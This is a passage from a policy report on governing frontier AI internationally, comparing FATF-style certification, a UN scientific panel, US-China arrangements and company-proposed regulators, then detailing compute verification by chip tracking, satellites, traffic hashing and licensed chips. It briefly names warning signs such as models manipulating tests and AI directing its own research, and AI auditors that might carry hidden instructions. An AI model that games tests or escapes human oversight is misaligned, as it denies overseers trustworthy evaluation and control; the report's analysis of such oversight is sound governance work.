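Most of the pressure then comes from banks. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can be fined billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. Many banks therefore stop doing business in blacklisted countries, which largely cuts those countries off from the world's financial system. Grey-listed countries pay more for finance and lose investment. Their governments have a strong reason to change the law, although the FATF itself has fined nobody. Trager considers the method highly effective at changing what states do. FATF membership has grown from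 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization also set standards for governments to apply, but neither inspects companies. Other countries enforce the standards when foreign ships and aircraft arrive. Port officials can detain a ship that does not meet them, and a government can refuse to recognise the safety certificates of a country that supervises its airlines badly.

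Trager wants governments to build an AI body on this pattern and thinks they could do it within months. A summit or a meeting of ministers would found it by declaration, so no parliament would have to ratify anything first. Members would then adopt safety standards together. His examples include a ban on developing models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and a requirement that states make their companies accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. Countries would also have to ensure that AI develops its own successors only under strict supervision, and that people can stop the process.

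The organisation would review governments and leave companies to national regulators. Laws are public, so it could easily check whether a country had adopted a standard. In Trager's example, it could find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading American statutes and executive orders, without sending inspectors to California. But the existence of a law does not show that companies obey it. Trager partly addresses this by having the body collect data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers, and by having leading developers share information with it directly.

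The consequences would come through trade. The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not, and it would ask members to exchange AI technology only with certified countries. A member could refuse AI products whose supply chains ran through a badly regulated country. It could also refuse to sell such a country advanced chips, cloud services or the most capable models. Several countries control a step in making the hardware:

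- the Netherlands could hold back its lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips
- Germany could block exports of specialised optics
- South Korea could refuse to sell memory
- Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials for chipmaking.

Members could also reward compliance.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains an earlier version of the trade rule and took the same three organisations as models. It suggested that a country might have to control its own imports and exports to obtain a certificate. The country would then lose the certificate if it kept selling chips to uncertified countries, and each new member would make staying out more expensive.

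It is doubtful that this would work on the countries that matter most. The FATF's lists are effective because almost every bank needs dollars, and the United States, which controls access to them, has supported the system from the start. Neither the United States nor China has ever been listed, but an AI body might have to list one of them. American companies depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for their chips, which would give the other members some leverage over the United States. But Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on the United States for their defence and would be very reluctant to use that leverage. The threat of listing looks much more credible against a third country that tried to attract developers with weak rules.

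Wagman also prefers finance as a model, but her design differs from Trager's in what it examines. It would start with a few shared commitments on risks that nearly everyone recognises. Panels of independent experts from governments and the private sector would then judge companies and states by real-world outcomes, because she expects any prescribed technical process to be obsolete within months. Compliance would bring trust and market access, and the consequences of non-compliance would grow over time. Judging outcomes would catch a country with good laws but careless regulators, which a review of its laws would miss. But it would also be slower and easier to dispute. A country accused of failing to keep AI under human control could argue about the evidence for years, but it could hardly deny that it has no law on incident reporting.

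Trager expects China and the United States to join if their trading partners do. Wagman thinks an understanding between the two is essential but not enough without a broader coalition such as the G20. She views the financial standards favourably as someone who helped design them, though she concedes that the system is "far from perfect".

### Scientists who only report

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, so this option wouldn't need a new body. The panel's members read the research and publish an assessment, and governments decide what to do about it. The panel can't require a company to hand over anything, so it would learn about a dangerous model inside a laboratory only if the company or a whistleblower told it.

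The obvious precedent for an AI panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, takes several years over each full assessment. On that schedule, an AI panel would describe models that companies had long since replaced, so it would need to publish at least every few months. But a panel can include every country. The UN's Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Other bodies could also use the panel's reports. If a standard banned models with serious biological risks, someone would have to identify them, and scientists from many countries would be more persuasive than a committee of officials.

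### An arrangement between Washington and Beijing

A two-country body could be very small. During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials met regularly in a joint commission to settle questions about their missile treaties, and officials responsible for AI could do the same.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, published in September 2026, Wagman describes what the two governments might discuss. She doesn't expect them to agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but neither gains from losing control of an AI system. They could therefore agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development work would slow down or stop when the signs appeared. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. Work would slow down or stop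 before any model had a catastrophic ability.

In a normal year, then, officials would compare indicators and usually do nothing. In a bad year, one government would have to tell its own companies to stop, and it would again fear slowing down alone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't verify, or that Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. Wagman replies that perfect verification is impossible, and that the aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice. That requires methods of detection, without which a bilateral body would have little to discuss except each side's assurances.

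### The bodies that company heads proposed

In June and July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed an oversight body. All three wanted the United States to set the terms and outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Dario Amodei proposes an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. It would administer the mandatory tests in his June plan. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let either government staff or private firms that the government authorises and inspects do the testing. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four risks in the plan and add protections against political favouritism. Abroad, he wants a coalition of democracies that would coordinate such rules, share chips and chipmaking equipment, and deny them to adversaries.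 Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and countries that are less naturally aligned could join if they met the standards.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a template. FINRA is a private non-profit body that licenses American brokers, makes and enforces rules for them, and is funded by their fees. It is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency (Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026)). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an equivalent for AI, funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Any model that scored above set thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as frontier, whichever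 country it came from, and developers of weaker models would be exempt. Companies would share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The staff would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write their own, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

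Altman proposed an international forum under American leadership in the Financial Times. He named aviation safety, financial standards and the IAEA as models. His plan looks more like the FATF than the "IAEA for AI" that Axios calls it. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that followed the rules would get access to frontier models and markets. That is close to what Trager suggests, except that the United States would be in charge and the reward would include products from OpenAI and other American companies.

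OpenAI had proposed weaker oversight at home. The evaluator in its June blueprint cannot block deployment. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) contrasts this sharply with the plan Anthropic published eight days later.

Hassabis's idea attracted the most support. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies endorsed it, and David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

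FINRA's record is a warning, though. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that pay for it. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, says some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, but SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so its count should be treated with some caution. Bennett's criticism carries more weight because it concerns the department he ran.

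An AI body would probably be easier to capture than FINRA. FINRA oversees thousands of brokerages, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would pay a large part of the budget. The companies would also know much more about their models than the body's examiners. So Hassabis's plan to let them help design the first tests is practical, but it gives them influence when the body is weakest. Axios notes that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than companies that already have lawyers and security teams. Yoshua Bengio, according to Kahn, wants independent audits of whether companies meet the rules and a precise timetable for making the rules mandatory. Both would help, as would a levy set by law, since a company could not then threaten to withhold its contribution.

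International bodies are open to the same pressure if companies sit on them. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has suggested a variant of the FATF in which non-state members would hold a third of the votes. Each state's votes would depend on how many leading AI companies it hosted, with a minimum of one vote. If the United States hosted six and France hosted one, the United States would have six times as many votes as France.

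An American body could nevertheless set rules for much of the world. Foreign developers would have to pass its tests to reach American customers, and other governments might accept its results, as many drug regulators rely in practice on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But as Kahn points out, a government that built a model for its own military could skip the tests, because it would not care about selling the model in the United States.

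### Speed

A body founded by declaration can start much sooner than one that needs a treaty. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953 and the IAEA was founded in July 1957, but it did not begin to inspect all the nuclear material in most countries until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The FATF published its first forty recommendations within a year of its founding, though it did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000, eleven years after the summit that created it. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, a response Trager holds up as an example for AI. A few months may be enough to found Trager's organisation and agree on standards, but members would still have to pass laws, and reviewers would have to read them, before anyone could fairly list a country as uncooperative.

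A national body could begin even sooner. Hassabis told Axios that the body he proposes could ideally be running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). It could start that quickly largely because submission would be voluntary.

### Who would have a seat

About 200 jurisdictions follow the FATF's standards, but it has only 40 members, so around 160 governments apply rules they have no vote on. Most of them belong to regional groups that take part in its work, but the FATF can still list them under standards that others adopted. Similarly, the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts, is in principle open to all, but countries must endorse the OECD's AI principles to join, even if they had no say in them (Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*).

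James Görgen, an adviser at Brazil's industry ministry, sees the American proposals as worse. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) describes the three company heads' plans as parts of one system, designed by the regulated companies for themselves. He fears that poorer countries will lose jobs and supply data, energy and minerals while institutions in Washington and allied capitals manage the transition for their own members. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, also thinks an American instrument or an alliance against China would lack legitimacy. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026) wants developing economies and middle powers to have a voice from the start.

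China has offered an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to help developing countries build and use AI. China founded it in Shanghai in July 2026 with 28 other countries by Görgen's count, while Perfil's column gives 38 members. Prothom Alo's Bengali edition of the same column adds that all the founding members are partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. The organisation gives smaller countries a seat, but on terms that China set.

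Smaller states may not need to choose. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the African Union, the G20 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The bodies' methods differ, but they have converged on priorities such as accountability, data protection and security cooperation. Turbov concludes that countries can accept each other's rules when the protections are equivalent, even if the rules are not identical, and that ASEAN gains influence by hosting American, Chinese and Indian initiatives on its own terms. Accepting each other's rules works for many uses of AI, but it is harder to apply to limits on training. Two countries with different compute limits do not offer equivalent protection, because a developer could move to the one with the higher limit.

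### What Washington and Beijing would accept

Trump's opposition to international rules makes an inspectorate very unlikely while he is president. A body like the FATF would require less of countries, and the United States already belongs to the FATF and to the aviation and maritime organisations. But his administration relies on voluntary testing, so if the standards required countries to make testing compulsory, federal law would fall short from the start. Trump would then have to change the law or accept an international body's finding that the United States doesn't comply.

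*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that China has proposed a series of multilateral AI initiatives since 2023 and supports UN-led frameworks, while Washington remains wary of such forums. Beijing has much less reason to accept a body under American leadership, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* doubts that it would heed one. Amodei's coalition would be harder still for China to join, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* instead recommends an agreement that leaves out human rights and constitutional values and covers only the technical steps needed to keep AI under control. That would probably bring in more governments, but a country could then use AI to watch its whole population and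 still be in good standing.

American control need not be permanent. The US government ran the internet's central directory of names and addresses for about three decades before handing it to an international community in 2016. *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (Pyzyk, 2026) identifies only one notable abuse, when the Bush administration blocked the .xxx domain for pornography, but that one abuse strengthened Russian and Chinese efforts to move control elsewhere. An AI body might meet less resistance if it announced a date for its own handover, although AI has no single directory that everyone must use.

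If neither power will go first, other governments could. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU require pre-release testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets, and that they agree on a plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 (PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026)). These governments could found Trager's body by declaration and certify each other. Since almost no frontier developers are based in their countries, the certificates would have little effect on OpenAI or DeepSeek until members denied an uncertified model access to their markets.

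## Checking compliance through chips and data centres

Members of an agreement will want evidence of what other countries do with their chips, whichever body runs it. Koopmanschap and Barten give inspectors three tasks: monitoring what declared data centres run, tracking every new chip into a declared site, and finding undeclared sites. The declared sites and the chips in them form the control regime.

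All three tasks have to succeed, because a government that wanted to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to get caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance at the weakest point. Suppose inspectors would notice 95 percent of violations in declared data centres but find only 30 percent of hidden ones. The regime would then catch about 30 percent of determined cheats, and better cameras in the declared data centres would not raise that figure. Yet when Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight published proposals, they found more attention to checking declared sites than to either of the other tasks.

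### What declared data centres run

Owners would first declare how many chips they have and what they use them for. Inspectors would then need to find out whether the chips did that work and whether they did anything else.

| Method | What inspectors collect | What they learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and resident inspectors | Access to the building, chips and staff | Whether the declared chips are there and unaltered | Usable now |
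| Cameras that reveal tampering | Continuous video | Whether anyone moves or modifies equipment | The IAEA already uses cameras at nuclear sites |
| Power meters | Electricity use | A rough total of the computing done | Usable now |
| Workload classifiers | Power, memory and network readings | Whether the chips are training a model | Usable where the operator cooperates |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips or leaves the building | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Designs, with a pilot under way |
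| Rerunning declared work | Saved copies of the model, data and code | Whether the declared run produces the declared model | Pilot under way; large training runs need more research |
| Logging built into chips | Signed records from each chip | How much computing it did, and with what code | Needs research |

The readiness ratings mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Most of the mechanisms a treaty would rely on still need years of research, with physical inspection one exception. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they may understate the progress of chipmakers or intelligence agencies.

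Inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them. Power meters help a little, because inspectors can estimate from a site's electricity use how much work the chips did and compare it with the declared jobs. But these estimates have a margin of error, and at a large site even a small margin can hide a lot of computing. If a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and the estimate is accurate to within 5 percent (an illustrative figure), the uncertainty equals the output of 5,000 chips. Running at 35 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week.

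Software can also guess from power and network readings whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports that such classifiers were right 95 percent of the time across ten model designs in clouds whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to fool them.

Inspectors can check more exactly by repeating part of the declared work. During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and records the data and code used in between. Inspectors later pick a few intervals at random, load the snapshot from the start of each, repeat the training with the recorded data and code, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. Because the developer can't predict which intervals they will pick, it has to keep honest records of all of them.

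Rerunning a computation doesn't always reproduce the original result, even when the developer reported it honestly. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so inspectors have to allow small discrepancies, which makes the check less strict. In 2026 DeepSeek released software that removes this variation, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Rerunning declared work also does nothing to expose work that the operator left out of its records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would make such omissions harder to get away with:

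1. All traffic into and out of the data centre passes through the device.
2. The device computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. Inspectors receive the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and reruns the computation without showing the data to the inspectors.

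If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. That chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one. If only one record in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to about 27 percent.

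The device's main attraction is that neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive optical splitters, which divide a light signal without processing it, let the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors and let the inspectors check that nobody changed the hashes on the way. Because the device monitors traffic, it could miss secret work whose results never left the building. Inspectors would also have to make sure the building had no other connection to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody had done so when they published the design.

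Pilots of related equipment have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system the company is building to recheck the work of a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including the failures. Amodo builds this hardware, so it has an interest in presenting it optimistically, and a single rack is far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips. But Lucid's site provides hostile testing, which most published designs lack.

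Chips could also report their own activity. An H100 already counts its operations and can prove to a remote user which software it is running. Nvidia designed these features for debugging and for cloud customers, and they don't protect against an owner who can open the chip. Ansari also notes that the proof does not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include all frontier training. Stronger versions would need new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough of the world's chips had the feature.

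*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a more hopeful estimate that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two estimates differ mostly because they concern different equipment. The Oxford scheme would install separate checking devices in existing data centres, so verification would not have to wait for owners to replace their chips. Baker and colleagues also think external devices are the best way to adapt existing hardware, but they expect that a determined state could get round either kind of equipment until much more research is done.

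If inspectors still have doubts, they can demand that the operator switch off the chips, then check that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this last resort reliable enough to make the task achievable now, which is probably right for a small number of large sites. But a shutdown would also stop the permitted work there, including services that millions of people may use, so governments would be reluctant to demand it on weak evidence.

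### Following new chips

Governments can track new chips because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that would use this concentration. Manufacturers would report each AI chip as it went through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a declared data centre, and inspectors would compare the records from each stage. Governments would normally bar chips and chipmaking machines from leaving the regime, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. The resulting register would give the location of every chip made since the agreement began.

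Some of this already exists. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and analysts can use customs data to look for diverted shipments. Ansari rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term, along with software that checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers after t seconds cannot be further away than

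distance = speed of light × t ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server after ten milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check can't locate a chip that doesn't reply, but inspectors would know that the chip needs investigating.

Chip tracking doesn't depend on the size of a data centre, because it follows each chip separately. It would weaken if more countries learned to make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. As dangerous models come to need less computing power, less advanced factories could be enough to supply their chips, but those factories would still be easier to find than small data centres.

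China's chip factories lag behind TSMC's, though Ansari reports disagreement about how far. If they supplied enough chips for frontier training, those chips would not appear in records from Taiwan and the Netherlands, and the register would be complete only if China admitted inspectors to its factories. Ansari guesses that chipmaking could stay concentrated until somewhere between 2032 and 2036. Governments might need most of that time, because chips that report on themselves might take until 2034 to become common if work started now.

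The register would also start with a gap, since companies had already bought millions of chips before anyone agreed to track them.

### Finding undeclared sites

To find the remaining sites, inspectors would combine satellite images, electricity data, building permits, sales records, intelligence and insiders' reports into a list of suspected sites to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten think this task will be the first to fail as dangerous sites get smaller.

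Koopmanschap and Barten's best evidence on chip ownership comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. It estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (about 78 percent) to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to owners in China. The rest belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

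Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. In a separate catalogue, Epoch AI located data centres that housed only 15 percent of the 20.2 million. It was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a full search would find more. Governments could also require the known owners to declare their sites, so that inspectors could concentrate on the unknown ones.

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket, and an entire installation of 100 fits in a shipping container.

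The researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether data centres can be found in satellite images by building software to look for them. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test shows that small sites are hard to detect, but the sample had too few of them to establish exactly where detection begins to fail.

Electricity records could narrow the search if the power companies cooperated. Data centres draw about the same power day and night, unlike most offices, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, which is a manageable number to check. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power. At that size, electricity records would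 be useful mainly for confirming a suspicion raised by other evidence.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge several limits to these findings:

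- The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.
- Their study of deliberate concealment is thin, so its estimates are very uncertain.
- They consider only specialised AI chips, leaving out ordinary graphics cards.
- They ask what is technically possible, without considering law, cost or sovereignty.
- They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should follow a detected breach.

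If chip tracking worked, the search for hidden sites would matter mostly in an agreement's early years. No new chips would reach a hidden site, so its owner would have to rely on the chips it already had. Insiders would also have more time to report the site. But the chips would remain useful for years, and better algorithms would let the owner do more with them.

### How detection limits the choice of threshold

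The size of site that inspectors can find affects which limits on training they can enforce. As an illustration, suppose each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and a training run achieves 35 percent of that. A hidden site with N chips would reach a limit of L operations in

time in seconds = L ÷ (N × 10¹⁵ × 0.35)

| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
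|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |

Satellite monitoring would work fairly well for a limit of 10²⁷ operations, as in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Satellites might miss a site with slightly fewer than 10,000 chips, but that site would need more than nine years to exceed the limit. The same site would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the halt plan by Scher and colleagues, in about three days, and a site with 1,000 chips would reach it in about a month. Satellites would therefore contribute very little to enforcing the lower limit, which would depend on chip records and informants.

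Governments could also set the limit by deciding how long a hidden training run should take. If they can reliably find sites of 10,000 chips or more and want any hidden run to take at least a year, they need a limit of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If they could find sites of 1,000 chips, they could lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A limit of 10²⁶ would be easy to enforce, but it would not prevent the harm if models trained with 10²⁵ operations are already dangerous. In that case, governments might reasonably choose the lower limit and accept that they would be less sure of catching violations.

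Hidden training takes less time as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a hidden site that would need nine years to train a particular model today would need about 11 months to train an equally capable one a little over two years from now. Baker and colleagues accept that checks can't prevent others from ever reaching a given level of ability. They think verification should focus on the newest models, so that governments understand them and can prepare defences before other people can build them.

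Counting one site at a time may also understate the problem. Training normally requires fast connections between chips, so developers put them in the same place. But Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up as frontier models grow. If it does, inspectors will have to consider the total number of missing chips as well as the largest hidden site. A million H100-equivalents working together at 35 percent of peak speed would reach 10²⁷ operations in about 33 days.

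### Checking limits on research

Limits on research, such as those in the halt plan, would be much harder to verify than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of them. The halt plan, which Scher also worked on, would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

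Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need more compute to find out which ones still work. A secret group could make discoveries on a few chips but would struggle to confirm them without a larger site. One of Scher's most useful suggestions is therefore that inspectors review the code of training runs in monitored data centres and look for methods that nobody has published or declared. The review would not stop a group that had its own hidden data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult case.

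Researchers are easier to check than experiments. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Whistleblowers could also report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher would add anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews quickly, as Baker and colleagues also point out, but how well these worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

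Companies that already do similar work would face closer supervision. Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms includes full-time auditors, like the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at nuclear plants since 1978. Companies might have to register research plans in advance and have several employees sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. AI systems could read a company's code and pass only suspected violations to human inspectors. That would protect most of the company's secrets, but inspectors would need to know that the AI had read everything and that nobody had manipulated it.

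Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it applies to a world in which people do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project would need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to monitor what the models were working on. AI companies already scan users' requests for forbidden purposes and could add AI research to the list. But a model needs relatively few chips to run, so the scans would have to cover almost all chips.

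This difficulty also applies to Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may help build its successors. A regulator would have to examine how a company uses the model internally, because measuring training compute would not show whether the company was complying. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that on-site inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most compute and limit how long AI agents work without supervision. This would probably catch a large automated research programme. It would be much harder to notice an agent suggesting one small improvement to an engineer, and hard to say whether that broke the rule.

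Scher does not try to define which research an agreement should ban, though the definition would affect every method of checking compliance. It is much easier for inspectors to check whether a company trained any new model than whether a programming improvement was meant for permitted safety work. A broad ban would be easier to check but would stop more useful research and give officials more power over scientists. Scher warns that governments could use the tools for checking compliance for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

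### Chips that need several governments' approval

Governments could try to prevent violations, rather than look for them afterwards, by making chips that run only with permission. In one design, each chip would need a digital licence that expired after a set period. Without a new licence, the chip would stop or slow down, in one version to 1 percent of its normal speed. The basic idea is familiar, since the American chipmaker Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. One proposed system for AI chips would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks over each chip, so that disabling one block would not defeat the system. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small could resist a well-equipped attacker.

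The obvious objection is that whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's AI industry. Most advanced chips come from American companies, and few governments would let the United States switch off their data centres. The IAEA has no comparable power over nuclear plants. Several researchers have therefore proposed shared control, in which a large training run could start only after all or a majority of the governments in a defined group had signed it with their own cryptographic keys. Ansari compares this to the rule that two people must authorise a nuclear launch, and rates the proposal speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

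The voting rule would matter as much as the cryptography. If every government had to sign, any one of them could block everybody's training. With a majority rule, a group of allies could outvote a rival. The system would also need a rule for governments that did not respond, because counting silence as consent would require them to respond in time to stop a dangerous run, while counting it as refusal would let them block a run by doing nothing. A rule requiring both signatures might be acceptable between the United States and China alone, since each could retaliate if the other refused without good reason, but each would still be giving a rival a veto over its most valuable computing work.

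Even if governments agreed on all this, they would need new chips. Older chips without the feature would still work, so for years after shared control was introduced, it would depend on tracking chips and searching for hidden sites.

### What verification costs in secrecy

The most useful information for inspectors is also the most sensitive for companies. Satellite images reveal almost nothing about a model, but rerunning a training job requires its weights, code and data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Records kept for inspectors may also include customers' conversations, and European privacy law could make it difficult to store these for as long as inspectors might ask for them. Governments also worry that a list of data centres could be used to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where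 their nuclear weapons bases were.

The technical answer is for inspectors and the company to jointly secure a small cluster of computers. The company would send in its confidential data, and the cluster would run the agreed tests and output only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried a related method, which uses security features in the chips, to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the cluster, and neither could investigate anything that the agreed tests did not cover. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

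AI Frontiers proposes giving up most of the secrecy instead. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. This would need no new technology, because the companies already keep these records. The commentary cites the precedent of American and Russian inspectors, who counted warheads at each other's bases. It argues that companies would lose little, because their secrets can already get out when employees change jobs, researchers publish their findings, or foreign governments use spies and cyberattacks.

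The proposal's great strength is that governments could start quickly with existing methods and replace some of the inspectors with better technology later. But the argument about secrets seems too optimistic. A government that steals some of a company's methods still has to guess at the rest, whereas a resident inspector could read the complete record of what worked and what failed. Warhead inspectors, by contrast, counted weapons without learning how to build them. The country with the better models would also lose more from these inspections, which the Trump administration is unlikely to accept.

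Having AI systems read the records and alert people only to suspected violations would reduce how much of them people see. Both governments would then have to trust the same AI, and each would want to check it for hidden instructions from the other.

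## Incident reports and alert lines between governments

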